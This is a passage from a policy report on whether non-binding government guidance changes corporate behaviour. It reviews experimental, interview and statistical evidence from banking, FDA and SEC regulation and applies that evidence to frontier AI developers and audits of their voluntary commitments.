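Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld tested how fines affect contributions to a shared pool in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (2006). Groups played with no rule, a fine too small to deter, or a fine large enough to deter. The experimenters imposed the rule in some sessions, and the players voted on it in others. The large fine worked well. The small fine had little effect when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions were much higher in groups that had voted for it. Tyran and Feld argue that a vote for the rule led players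 to expect cooperation from the others, and that most people contribute more when they think others will.

Groups that vote for a rule may contain more cooperative people. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman controlled for this in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010) by having a computer override some votes at random, which let them compare players who had voted the same way. They found that a policy still raised cooperation about 40 percent more when the players had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it.

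The students' vote is limited evidence that commitments work better when AI companies help to write them, because the students voted for a rule with a fine, and the experimenter could see every violation and collect the money. The companies that signed the Joint Commitment accepted no fine, and outsiders can see only part of what they do. A signatory that cannot tell whether its rivals are keeping their word has less reason to expect cooperation, and the vote was effective because students expected others to cooperate.

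In *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games* (2008), Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova examined what a stated obligation adds to a weak incentive. They told players to contribute at least a certain minimum and backed it with occasional checks and small rewards and penalties, too weak to make contributing profitable. They isolated the obligation's effect by changing only the minimum and keeping the incentive the same. Players contributed more when the minimum was higher, but contributions declined over repeated rounds, and an unexpected increase in the minimum raised them only temporarily. A government that relied on such guidance might have to keep renewing it.

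Rachel Croson and Melanie Marks tested something closer to pure guidance in *The Effect of Recommended Contributions in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2001). In their game, the group received a benefit only if total contributions reached a threshold. The experimenters recommended an amount for each player, with no penalty for ignoring it. When the players valued the benefit equally, the recommendation made little difference, presumably because an equal split was obvious. When they valued it differently, the recommendation helped groups reach the threshold.

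A threshold changes the problem, because a player whose contribution would complete the total has a selfish reason to make it. The hard part is agreeing on who gives how much. Some AI guidance deals with similar problems. For example, companies might gladly use a common format for incident reports if they knew everyone else would. A recommendation is less likely to settle whether a company should delay a profitable model while its rivals go ahead.

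The students in such experiments typically play for the price of a meal or two, so generosity costs them little. A frontier developer that delays a release may lose customers worth many millions of dollars, and its directors must answer to investors for the loss. It also decides through committees and lawyers, who may care less than a student about what feels fair. But companies have reasons to comply that an anonymous student lacks, because they will deal with the same officials for years, they have reputations, and a court may one day examine what they did. The experiments therefore can't show whether AI companies would respond more or less strongly than students. They also leave out the legal question in the invented example, because every player knew what the rule required and didn't have to worry that a judge would later read it differently.

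## Interviews and surveys: why firms follow guidance they may ignore

A company that ignores an agency's guidance may need something from the same officials a month later. To learn how such pressures work, Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo interviewed 135 people whose jobs involve guidance for *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019). He spoke to most of them for 60 to 90 minutes between September 2016 and July 2017. About half worked in industry and a quarter were career officials. Most of the rest worked for campaign groups or unions. Their work covered eight fields of federal regulation: the environment, food and drugs, workplace safety, energy, agriculture, aviation, health programmes such as Medicare, and banking.

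The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, commissioned Parrillo's study. Its members and agency contacts gave him the first names, and he asked those people whom else to interview. He pursued referrals furthest at the EPA and the FDA, whose specialists made up almost half the sample. He kept the interviews open-ended because nobody had studied the everyday use of guidance closely enough to know what to ask.

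He agreed with critics such as Robert Anthony that companies often have no practical choice but to follow guidance, and that officials are sometimes unwilling to consider alternatives. But he found that the pressure varies a great deal, and that the structure of a regulatory scheme largely predicts how strong it will be. He also found that officials seldom set out to coerce anyone. Most of the pressure comes from powers that Congress gave the agency, so companies would feel it whatever the officials intended.

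A sample built by referral cannot show how common an attitude is. Edward Rubin, who reviewed the study for the online journal Jotwell in 2022, accepted this but found it convincing when several people with decades of experience called a practice widespread. That's reasonable, but people who recommend one another may also have accepted the same opinions without testing them. The conclusion about officials' good faith needs the most caution, because 93 of the 135 interviewees were current or former agency officials. The conclusions about pressure are safer, since anyone can check which agencies issue permits and how often they inspect.

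### Four sources of pressure

Guidance is hardest to ignore when a company needs the agency's approval. A drug company must persuade the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and the studies can cost $100 million. A former senior FDA official gave Parrillo two rules for getting approval: find out what the FDA wants, then "do it and don't argue". If a company proposes a different kind of study, the agency may reply that this will be "a review issue". The company must then pay for the study before learning whether it is acceptable. According to a trade association official, companies seeking approval almost always follow even draft guidance.

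An agency can also apply pressure by delaying a decision. Car makers cannot ship a new model until the EPA certifies its emissions, so the agency can put their investment at risk by continuing to ask questions, even if it never refuses. A paper mill must renew its air permit every five years, but the old permit stays in force while officials consider the application, so the mill is freer to argue. An EPA official said that pesticide makers do whatever the agency asks before registration, but afterwards can answer, "thanks, we're not interested".

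**Continuous monitoring.** Several agencies may examine the same bank, and their teams spend weeks reading its documents and interviewing its staff. Because the rules are so complicated that every bank breaks some, a bank wants its examiners to believe that its mistakes are honest. A former senior Federal Reserve official advised banks never to tell an examiner that something was "only guidance". Another interviewee recalled an examiner who criticised a bank by citing his own article in the Federal Reserve's magazine. She and her colleagues thought this improper, but the bank did not want a fight.

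A researcher who had worked in consumer finance thought that a bank would not antagonise its regulator over a line of business worth $10 million or $20 million, but might do so over $100 million. Some of the fear of retaliation may be unfounded, though a company that feels it will still follow the guidance. Several people who knew the FDA well said that companies exaggerated the risk, and one pointed out that the scientists who review a drug may not know about the company's dispute with another part of the agency.

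Drug companies leave most of their dealings with the FDA to regulatory affairs staff, who usually trained in science or engineering. Coleen Klasmeier, a former FDA lawyer who ran a law firm's FDA practice, said these employees regard disagreement with the agency as "failure" and guidance as "the law". The company's lawyers might see a good argument for departing from the guidance, but they usually don't make the decision. Richard Naples, the chief regulatory officer of the medical device maker Becton Dickinson, had taken lawyers to only a handful of FDA meetings in twenty-five years. Many compliance officers at banks and healthcare companies care little whether an instruction comes from a regulation or from guidance.

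**The expected cost of enforcement.** Parrillo divides this into four parts. Let p be the chance that the agency detects and pursues a company, K the cost of the proceedings whatever their outcome, q the chance that the company loses, and S the sanction if it does. The expected cost of departing from the guidance is then

p(K + qS)

A good legal argument reduces q but not K, which includes legal bills, managers' time and bad publicity. Bad publicity hurts most when the alleged victims do business with the company. In accounting fraud cases, share prices fell about seven times as much as the later penalties and settlements could explain, while in pollution cases the publicity seemed to cost companies nothing extra.

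The clearest example of a large S is the power to exclude a healthcare provider from Medicare and other federal programmes. The government has used it against 3,000 to 4,000 people and firms a year, and some hospitals closed soon after being excluded. A provider facing exclusion can't risk testing its legal theory, even if it would probably win. Fines deter large companies less, because even billions of dollars may be a manageable share of what a drug company earned from the product.

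Scores of Parrillo's interviewees explained why companies follow guidance, but only four mentioned that courts might defer to it. Few companies get far enough in a dispute for deference to matter. The interviews took place before *Loper Bright*, but they suggest the decision will change what companies do much less than it changes what their lawyers argue in court.

### Where guidance has little force

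The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has none of these advantages over most employers. It approves nothing in advance, it has so few inspectors that the average workplace might see one about once a century, and its fines are often only a few thousand dollars. A former OSHA official said that the average construction company or manufacturer followed its guidance "not at all". The largest companies have safety departments, but their specialists may know more than OSHA does and are more willing to question its advice.

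The CFPB has a similar problem with the more than 15,000 payday lenders, debt collectors and other nonbank financial firms, many of which never face an examination. One former official said such firms often "hope the agency will never find them".

Under the Clean Water Act, the same guidance can be powerful or weak depending on whether a landowner consults the government before building. If the owner asks the Army Corps of Engineers whether a property needs a permit, the Corps applies the guidance and the owner has little choice but to accept the answer. If the owner builds without asking, the EPA has to find the site and prove in court that the statute covers it. After guidance in 2007 made the statute's coverage unclear for more properties, the EPA's director of water enforcement wrote that the agency lacked the resources to investigate them all.

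The FTC's consumer protection work shows the limits of guidance, even with reputable companies. David Vladeck, who used to run that work, told Parrillo that the agency sued about twenty-five fraudulent debt-settlement companies before it had a rule against their practices. It had to prove each case separately, and many other companies carried on until the FTC made a binding rule. Against reputable companies, the FTC could usually win only if they fell below the industry's existing standards, so its guidance could restore a standard that had slipped but could rarely create a higher one.

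### Why agencies refuse exceptions

Guidance would be less of a burden if officials readily accepted other ways of meeting the law. They don't, partly because a company's competitors want equal treatment. Eric Schaeffer, a former head of civil enforcement at the EPA, said companies negotiating a settlement would ask whether the agency would demand the same of everyone else in the industry. Adam Kushner, who later held the same job, used to tell companies that they might think his penalty policy arbitrary, but at least it was "equal arbitrariness". He depended on companies to report their own violations, and they would stop if they thought a rival could get better terms. At the FDA, Klasmeier heard far more complaints that reviewers ignored guidance than that they followed it too closely.

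Many companies care more about getting an answer than about what the answer is. A former Medicare official said healthcare providers mainly feared buying equipment and then learning that the government would not pay for its use. Companies can dislike leniency if it is vague. A senior environmental lawyer at a very large company objected when the EPA announced that a type of violation was a "low priority", because the lawyer could no longer tell colleagues that "rules are rules" while competitors stopped complying. The lawyer thought large companies were about evenly split on whether they wanted such announcements. This is a problem for interim guidance, much of which describes enforcement priorities.

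Officials also worry that Congress, the press and campaign groups will accuse them of favouritism. A former senior EPA official said that staff might tell a company, "You're right, but there's nothing I can do for you." Each exception also encourages other companies to ask for one, and considering requests takes time. The Army Corps makes around 45,000 decisions a year on whether the Clean Water Act covers a piece of land, so its staff work from something close to a checklist.

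Parrillo thinks most of these reasons are legitimate, since an agency that treats similar companies the same way is doing what the rule of law requires. He is much less sympathetic when officials refuse exceptions simply because they are sure the guidance is right. In that case they have in effect decided to make a rule, and they should go through notice and comment.

### Principled flexibility and its costs

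Parrillo's remedy is "principled flexibility". When officials let a company depart from guidance, they should write down their reasons, make them public, and apply the same reasoning to any company in a similar position from then on. Competitors could then use the exception too, and critics could check that it wasn't a favour. Officials could also turn down weaker requests by pointing to the facts that justified the first exception. Over time, the explanations would form something like case law.

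Judging each request to depart from guidance takes more work than refusing them all. Officials can't simply accept a company's evidence, because the company has every reason to leave out what doesn't help its case. A former deputy head of OSHA said staff feared being blamed for an accident if they approved an alternative after meeting with a company. Many agencies also require a senior official to approve each departure, which Parrillo describes as a bottleneck, because senior officials have the least time and know less of the technical detail. Companies also have a reason not to ask, since they must pay for research that their competitors can then use for free. Parrillo therefore wants agencies to concentrate on the guidance that companies feel most pressure to follow, especially where few people are demanding consistency.

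Exceptions also do little for people who never ask for one. If guidance promises companies lenient treatment, the people the statute protects may be worse off, but they rarely take part in individual cases. Parrillo proposes that agencies consult them, or groups that represent them, when writing the guidance.

He is wary of going further and requiring full rule-making procedures. In his *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo* (2018) to a House committee, he warned, much as Levin did, that an agency might respond by deciding each case as it came. He described a former official at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, who had spent thirty hours a week answering companies' questions by telephone. The answers were inconsistent, and companies that didn't call got no help. Published guidance at least gives everyone the same answer, even if the agency didn't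 consult the public about it.

### A survey of companies that commented on FDA policies

Companies can also make guidance easier to live with by influencing it before it becomes final. *Policies that Bind?* (Haeder and Yackee, 2020) reported a survey about 41 FDA policies, 20 made through notice and comment and 21 through guidance. The FDA is unusual because a statute requires it to take public comments on important draft guidance. A survey firm telephoned organisations that had commented on the policies and obtained 227 responses, a response rate of 38 percent (Yackee, 2021, *Guidance on Regulatory Guidance*).

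Fifty-one percent of respondents said organisations like theirs had more influence over guidance, and 35 percent said regulations. The rest said both or neither. Those who chose guidance were also more confident in their answer. A third thought it very or extremely likely that they would have more influence there, compared with 17 percent of those who chose regulations. Drug companies were especially likely to choose guidance.

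These opinions had some basis in fact. Two graduate students compared the comments with the FDA's final texts, and Yackee found that an organisation was almost 30 percent more likely to get some change on one of its main requests if the policy was guidance. This could mean that the FDA listens better when the procedure is less formal, or that industry finds it easier to weaken a policy that attracts less attention, but the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

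Many companies evidently think that the FDA relies too much on guidance, even though they also think guidance is easier to influence. In the same survey, 42 percent said the FDA often or nearly always used guidance when it should have made a regulation, and another 37 percent said it sometimes did. Organisations with more experience of federal rule-making were more critical.

The survey reached only organisations that had commented, and it included no question about whether guidance had made their legal position clearer. Nobody appears to have published a 2025 or 2026 survey of frontier AI developers or their regulators on that question. Researchers who conduct one should question a company's lawyers and compliance staff separately, because Parrillo's interviews suggest that they would give different answers.

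### The four pressures on frontier AI developers

Parrillo did not study AI companies, so applying his four pressures to them is this report's analysis. The table gives an assessment for December 2026.

| Pressure | US federal government | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-approval | None for releasing a model, but officials control exports and government contracts | None, but the Commission can order a recall | None |
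| Continuous monitoring | Regular but voluntary testing | Strong | Limited, mainly incident reports |
| Compliance staff | Present, with little legal backing | Present, with legal duties to carry out | Present, with legal duties to carry out |
| Expected cost of enforcement | Low for ignoring guidance, higher for breaking a promise | Potentially high | Moderate, mostly from lawsuits |

**Pre-approval** made guidance so powerful at the FDA, but it is largely missing for AI. None of the three governments requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. A provider in the EU that disagrees with the Commission's guidelines is in roughly the same position as the paper mill, because it can keep selling while it argues, unless the Commission orders a recall. In the United States, a developer that needs officials to lift an export control, as Anthropic did in June 2026, or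 that hopes to win a government contract has good reason to find out what else officials want. These powers are unrelated to CAISI's testing guidelines, but they could still make a developer reluctant to ignore the guidelines.

**Continuous monitoring** is strongest in the EU. The AI Office deals repeatedly with a small number of providers, whose duties are new and complicated enough that most will probably get something wrong. Like a bank, a provider has reason to show good faith before that happens, and signing the code of practice is an obvious way to do it. Meta's refusal to sign shows that a large company can resist. Several American developers also have regular contact with CAISI through their testing agreements, but CAISI can't punish anyone, so its goodwill matters less unless it influences other officials. The FDA interviews suggest that companies may act as if it does, with or without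 evidence. California hears from developers mainly when they report a serious incident, which is a poor basis for a relationship. OpenAI is an exception because it made a separate agreement with the state's Attorney General in 2025.

**Compliance staff** work for the whole company, so their pressure to follow guidance differs less from one government to another. But the law can strengthen their position. California's S.B. 53 makes large developers follow their own safety frameworks, which gives compliance staff a legal reason to object when a product team wants to skip a test. If the test is only in a federal guideline, they can only try to persuade the team. It's unclear whether AI safety staff will treat official guidance as drug companies' regulatory staff do. They may be more like the safety specialists at large industrial companies, who often know more than the regulator. An AI researcher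 who thinks CAISI has recommended the wrong test may ignore the recommendation or push the company to run a harder test.

The expected cost of enforcement depends partly on how much regulators can see. Frontier developers are few and famous, so they can't hide as a small debt collector can, but outsiders see little of their training and internal testing. California accuses OpenAI of keeping most of its testing incidents from the public. In the EU, fines can be large, but the AI Office's limited staff makes it less likely to pursue any given violation. The maximum penalty under S.B. 53 is small for a frontier developer. A public lawsuit by the state could do much more harm through legal fees, distraction and lost customers, especially if the state accuses the developer of misleading them.

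The main federal risk comes from the FTC's power over misleading safety claims, but Vladeck's experience suggests that FTC guidance would do little to raise standards across the industry. It would work best against a developer that had fallen well behind its competitors.

Of the three, the EU most resembles the fields in which companies followed guidance closely. Parrillo's results are least reliable for the US federal government, because every agency he studied had statutes to enforce. His interviewees followed guidance partly because they expected officials to use those statutes against them, and CAISI has no statute to enforce.

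Principled flexibility might also be easier for the AI Office than for the agencies Parrillo studied, since it supervises a few providers rather than tens of thousands of landowners. Publishing the reasons would be the hard part, because an explanation of why one model didn't need a particular test could reveal trade secrets or show attackers where the model is weak. The tests under the White House order of June 2026 are classified, so a developer can't reliably find out whether officials have given a competitor easier terms.

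## Statistical studies of earlier guidance

Parrillo's interviews show why companies follow guidance, but not how much it changes what they do. To measure that, researchers compare companies' behavior before and after an agency publishes guidance, preferably alongside similar companies the agency doesn't oversee. Without that comparison group, it is hard to rule out other causes. For example, banks may make fewer risky loans after new guidance because the economy has worsened, but in that case lenders outside the agency's supervision should have cut back too.

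Much of the best evidence comes from banking, because American banks report their large shared loans to supervisors one by one.

### What regulators asked of banks in 2013

A leveraged loan is a loan to a company that already has a lot of debt, often to pay for a takeover. A bank usually arranges the loan and divides it among several lenders, which is called syndication. This lending grew quickly after the financial crisis. In March 2013 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) published joint guidance on it. They gave banks until 21 May to comply, even though the guidance had no legal force.

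The regulators left each bank to define a leveraged loan, but listed common signs, such as total debt of more than four times the borrower's yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA). They also wanted banks to limit and track their total exposure, and to check that borrowers could pay down their debts within a reasonable time.

Bankers remembered the regulators' statement that debt above six times EBITDA "raises concerns for most industries". Suppose a company has an annual EBITDA of $100 million and would owe $650 million after a takeover. Its debt would be 6.5 times EBITDA, so the bank would have to justify the loan to its examiners. The examiners would also want to know whether the company could repay at least half of the debt, $325 million, within five to seven years.

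Lawyers and economists still disagree about how firm the guidance's figure of six was. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes it as a line above which loans received extra scrutiny, while White & Case's *Greater flexibility for leveraged lending* calls it a cap. *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) treats the guidance as having no numeric threshold. The economists are right about the wording, but a banker whose examiner questioned every loan above six had good reason to treat six as a cap.

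### When lending changed

Calem, Correa and Lee (2017), in *Prudential policies and their impact on credit in the United States*, used a register of syndicated loans that bank supervisors maintain. The register's quarterly data come from 18 banks that account for about 90 percent of the market. To approximate leveraged lending, they calculated the share of each lender's new term loans that went to companies rated BB or lower (speculative grade) from late 2009 to September 2015. This share averaged 71 percent at banks and was above 90 percent at nonbanks, such as investment funds.

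In simplified form, their model was

share = lender's usual level + gG + fF + market conditions + season + error

G equals 1 in the quarters just after the 2013 guidance. F equals 1 in the quarters just after the regulators issued a document of frequently asked questions (FAQ) on 7 November 2014 to clarify what they expected. Both equal 0 at other times. The coefficients g and f measure how much the share changed after each document, controlling for interest rates, market volatility and investor demand for junk bonds. Calem and colleagues estimated them separately for banks and nonbanks, and tried periods of one to four quarters after each document.

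The study found no reliable sign that the 2013 guidance reduced risky lending. The banks' share rose in the first quarter after it, and banks apparently carried on much as before for about a year and a half. After the FAQ, their share fell by 15 to 26 percentage points, depending on the period, while the nonbanks' share barely changed.

Calem and colleagues stress clarity in their conclusion, but their method can't separate the effect of a clearer text from the effect of examiners starting to insist that banks follow it. Regulators were also putting more pressure on banks at the time. In September 2014 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Federal Reserve had written to Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank, demanding that it fix its leveraged lending immediately. The regulators published the FAQ on the same day as a critical review of the banks' leveraged loans. Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending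 Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025), a law firm's account sympathetic to the banks, describes supervisory letters and "coercive meetings with banking groups". Calem and colleagues acknowledge that the FAQ may have been the culmination of such contacts.

They did test whether the Federal Reserve's 2015 stress tests could explain the drop in risky loans. Those tests, which estimate how large banks would cope in a crisis, included a sharp fall in companies' credit quality, which could have discouraged risky loans at about the same time. But banks outside the stress tests cut back as well, so the tests probably weren't the main cause.

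The results for foreign banks are harder to interpret. Their share fell by 27 to 40 points after the FAQ, compared with 4 to 16 points at US banks, and some of the US estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Calem and colleagues thought the guidance did not directly apply to foreign banks and suggested that Europe's debt crisis had made them cautious. However, American regulators supervise foreign banks' US branches, as Credit Suisse's experience shows. The gap between foreign and US banks also mostly disappears among the 125 most active lenders.

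Two other details make the headline figure less impressive. The study found no effect on loans rated CCC or lower, the riskiest kind, although banks may have made few of them to begin with. It also measured risky loans as a share of a bank's lending, not as an amount, so a bank could lower its figure by making more safe loans without refusing any risky ones.

### Where the loans went

A fall in risky lending by banks makes the financial system safer only if other lenders don't make those loans instead. Calem and colleagues could not test this well because nonbanks already lent almost entirely to speculative-grade companies, so the share of nonbank lending that went to such companies could hardly rise. The register also left out loans that nonbanks had arranged themselves.

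Kim and colleagues therefore compared leveraged lending by the largest, most closely supervised banks, by other banks, and by nonbanks. The largest banks reduced their lending most, and again only after the regulators had clarified the guidance. Nonbanks took over some of the business. Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks, but nonbanks did borrow more from banks after the guidance, possibly to pay for the extra loans.

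This is the "revolving door" of their title. A bank that turns down an indebted company may lend to a fund that then lends to the same company. The bank is safer than if it had made the loan itself, because the fund's investors take the first losses. But the bank's supervisors can no longer examine the original loan, and the bank still loses money if enough of the fund's borrowers fail together. Kim and colleagues concluded that the guidance had reduced banks' leveraged lending but doubted that it had made the financial system safer.

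Banks' lending to private credit funds has continued to grow. *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit* (Volkova, 2026) describes a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston report that traced this growth over the past decade but could offer only limited insight because the market is opaque.

Not all of this can be attributed to the guidance, though the regulators themselves came close to saying so in 2025, when the OCC (2025) and the FDIC blamed it for a "significant drop" in banks' market share without giving a figure. Winston & Strawn's *OCC and FDIC Rescind Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance* reports that many people in the market think competition was the main reason private lenders grew. Banks also face capital requirements that funds do not. The shift soon after 2014 fits the guidance well because it came from the banks under the closest supervision, but the next ten years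 of growth in private lending could have many causes.

Events in Europe followed a similar sequence. In 2017 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, issued non-binding guidance with the same six-times marker. A 2019 article in a banking law journal called the guidance a failure. White & Case cites the article as evidence that the market did not regard the guidance as binding. In 2022 the ECB wrote to bank chief executives to criticise how they were applying it. Later it required extra capital from several banks that had not complied. White & Case thinks EU banks may now be at a disadvantage, because the ECB has kept its guidance while American regulators have dropped theirs and Britain never had an equivalent. If so, some loans could move to banks in other countries as well as to funds.

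### The rule that Congress never received

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to Congress before it can take effect. Congress can then cancel the rule by passing a resolution that the President signs, or by overriding a veto. The Act's definition of "rule" covers more than legislative rules and can include a policy statement that an agency may lawfully issue without notice and comment.

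The bank regulators never sent the leveraged lending guidance to Congress. Senator Pat Toomey asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the Congressional Review Act required them to. The GAO answered on 19 October 2017 that the guidance was a rule under the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *GAO Issues Opinions on Applicability of Congressional Review Act to Two Guidance Documents*. Cleary Gottlieb's *GAO Determines Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance Is a Rule* (2017) counts this as the eighth such finding since 1996, and notes that agencies had rarely submitted supervisory guidance because they did not think the Act applied to it.

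The GAO cannot strike down a document, and it did not find that the regulators should have used notice and comment. Its finding was still awkward, because banks had reorganised a large business around guidance that, on the GAO's reading, may never have taken legal effect. Their behaviour had depended on what examiners would do, which the banks could observe, and hardly at all on whether the guidance was valid.

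It became harder to tell what examiners would do next. In early 2018 Joseph Otting, who then headed the OCC, said publicly that banks could make the leveraged loans they wanted if they had the capital and staff to manage them safely. Yet Mayer Brown reports that regulators kept enforcing the guidance after the GAO's finding. In September 2018 five financial agencies stated jointly that supervisory guidance lacks the force of law and that they intended to use fewer numerical thresholds in it. A&O Shearman's *Banks could remain cautiously optimistic after leverage guidance clarification* suggests that the statement was partly a response to the GAO.

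The OCC and the FDIC rescinded the guidance and the FAQ on 5 December 2025. They said the documents were too restrictive and so broad that they covered some loans to financially strong companies, and that the guidance had not been sent to Congress. They replaced it with eight general principles that contained no numbers, and promised notice and comment for any further guidance. The Federal Reserve had taken no similar step that month, according to White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*. The change gave banks more freedom, but it is less clear that it gave them more certainty. A banking group that answered to both the OCC and the Federal Reserve had one regulator that had abandoned the guidance and another that hadn't.

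### Commercial property loans in 2006

An earlier case allows a different comparison, between banks with the same supervisors. In January 2006 federal bank regulators proposed guidance on lending for commercial property, such as offices and shopping centres, and completed it in December. They planned to look more closely at a bank if its construction and land loans reached 100 percent of its capital, or if its commercial property loans reached 300 percent of capital and had grown by at least half in three years. They said these thresholds were not limits.

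*Assessing Targeted Macroprudential Financial Regulation*, by the Federal Reserve economists William Bassett and Blake Marsh, compares banks above and below the thresholds. After the guidance, banks above the thresholds increased their commercial property lending more slowly than their finances and the wider economy could explain. Calem and colleagues cite this as a significant effect on the most affected banks. The finding suggests that a published threshold can change behaviour even when the regulators who issued it insist that it isn't a limit.

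The comparison is imperfect because banks above the thresholds were more exposed to property and had more to lose when the market turned in 2007. Bassett and Marsh adjusted for differences between banks, but no adjustment can fully remove this problem.

They also found that the affected banks' lending to businesses grew more slowly, while their lending to households grew faster. Some of the activity may therefore have moved to another part of the same bank. Supervisors could still see it there, unlike loans that move to a private fund, but household lending was also risky in 2006, just before the American housing market collapsed.

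The thresholds turned out to be well chosen. In a 2013 study for the OCC and the Federal Reserve, Friend, Glenos and Nichols found that 23 percent of the banks that exceeded both thresholds failed in the 2008 to 2011 downturn, compared with 0.5 percent of those that exceeded neither. But the regulators set the thresholds too late for many of the riskier banks to shrink their property loans before the crash.

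### Faster approval for medical devices

Published criteria can also help companies know what to put in an application. Ariel Stern studied this in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), using FDA records of high-risk medical devices, such as heart implants, which need approval before sale. She compared the first device of each type to win approval with later devices of the same type.

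Stern found that companies pioneering a new type of medical device waited longer for approval than later entrants, whereas earlier studies of drugs had found that regulators favoured the first product in a class. The difference was 7.2 months, or 34 percent, which implies a wait of about 28 months instead of 21. She estimated that a delay of this length adds up to more than 7 percent of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if they found the delay harder to afford.

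Approval times had little to do with how technologically novel a device was, and they fell meaningfully once the FDA had published objective guidelines for evaluating that type of device. Much of the delay therefore seems to have come from the company and the agency working out what evidence an application should contain, rather than from reviewers needing time to understand a new technology. The pioneer had to do that work, and later companies benefited from it.

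The FDA, however, tends to publish guidelines after it has dealt with several similar devices, so its reviewers may have become faster partly through experience. Publishing criteria before anybody understands a technology well might save less time. It could also lock in the wrong test, the danger Cortez saw in the FDA's long-lived software policy.

Approval times also show only whether the process became quicker. A guideline that leaves out an important test would speed up approval too, and patients would bear the risk.

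### More disclosure, not always more information

In October 2011, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance on how public companies' existing disclosure duties under general securities law applied to cyberattacks. *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors* (Li, No and Wang, 2018) compares companies' annual reports from before and after the guidance. In the earlier years, companies that mentioned cyber risk were more likely to report an incident later, so the mention gave investors useful information. After the guidance, whether a company mentioned cyber risk at all no longer predicted incidents.

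A likely reason is that mentioning cyber risk had become the safe thing to do. A warning distinguishes vulnerable companies if only they include it, but not if all companies copy similar language from one another. A government that counted mentions would have concluded that the guidance worked. Guidance that asks AI companies to discuss catastrophic risk could easily produce similar boilerplate.

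The SEC's 2010 guidance on climate risk had an even weaker effect, at least on companies that preferred not to disclose. Ceres, a non-profit that campaigns for sustainable investment, found in *Cool Response* (2014) that 41 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed nothing about climate change in their 2013 annual filings. Some may have judged that climate change did not matter to their business, and Ceres had no comparison group. But the SEC had also largely stopped questioning companies about their climate disclosures. By Ceres's count, it sent 49 letters on the subject in 2010 and 2011, three in 2012 and none in 2013. The GAO later found that only 14 of more than 41,000 SEC comment letters from January 2014 to August 2017 concerned climate change.

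The SEC could have done more, because it had securities law to enforce. The climate case resembles the first year and a half of the leveraged lending guidance, except that the SEC never went on to press for compliance.

### Banks and AI developers

Guidance changed behaviour most clearly where companies could measure themselves against it and expected officials to check. The leveraged lending guidance mentioned debt of six times EBITDA from the start, but a precise number alone was not enough. Activity moved to close substitutes when these were outside the regulators' reach. Guidance shortened delays when companies needed an official decision and did not know what evidence would secure it.

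Banks are unusually easy to influence in this way. Examiners work inside the largest ones all year. Besides the monitoring that Parrillo's interviewees described, they can lower a bank's confidential rating or hinder a merger. Statutes also forbid unsafe banking practices, so an examiner who cites guidance can fall back on binding law. If banks could largely ignore guidance for a year and a half despite these powers, one shouldn't expect AI developers to change expensive plans because of guidance from CAISI, which has no such powers.

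AI officials may sometimes find it easier than bank regulators to get companies to follow guidance. A bank seldom wants stricter limits on a profitable loan, whereas some AI developers already worry about the dangers that officials want them to test for. These developers may adopt good guidance because it saves them research. A before-and-after comparison could then overstate the guidance's effect, since they might have run the tests anyway.

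The AI Office is more like a bank supervisor, though it has no staff permanently inside the companies. The ECB's experience suggests that providers will study the Office's response to the first company that departs from its guidelines more closely than the guidelines themselves.

Displacement would probably be different for frontier AI too. Borrowers can take the same dollars from a fund as from a bank, but few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so guidance is unlikely to push that work quickly to unknown developers. Customers can move more easily. Those who find a model's safeguards inconvenient may choose a slightly weaker model from a company that never agreed to such safeguards, or download one and run it privately. A developer could also keep a model for its own staff if the guidance covered only public releases, much as banks shifted towards household loans after the 2006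 guidance.

Stern's result applies only where firms have to wait for a regulator. Developers need no approval to release a frontier model, so published criteria can't save them much waiting time. The criteria would help more with the early-access reviews under the White House order of June 2026, or with a request to lift an export control. The first developer to build a model with some new dangerous ability would be like Stern's pioneers. But later developers may not learn much from that developer's experience while the tests stay classified.

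AI researchers also lack the records that made the banking studies possible. Calem and colleagues had more than 56,000 quarterly observations of lenders from a register that supervisors had built for their own purposes. Nobody keeps a comparable register of which safety tests each developer ran, on which model and with what result. Researchers who score AI companies rely mostly on what the companies choose to publish, and guidance may change what a company publishes without changing what it does.

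## Audits of what AI companies did

To find out whether AI companies keep their promises, researchers usually take a document the companies have endorsed, break each promise into questions, and look for published evidence that the answer to each is yes.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments on what each had published by the end of 2024. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. All made the same eight promises, which Wang and colleagues split into 30 indicators, each scored zero or one.

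### Turning a promise into a yes-or-no question

The third commitment covers model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In the White House text, companies promised to limit access to "those whose job function requires it", but the text does not specify how they would show that they had done so.

Wang and colleagues made this phrase a separate indicator. To earn the point, a company had to show publicly that only authorised staff who needed the weights for their work could access them. Restrictions on access to data or code did not count. Two of the researchers scored every company separately, using documents the team had found by hand and with an AI search tool, and recorded a source and a quotation for each decision. If they disagreed, the whole team discussed the case. Across all the indicators, the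 two agreed on 363 of 480 decisions, or about 76 percent. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so this agreement is weaker than it sounds.

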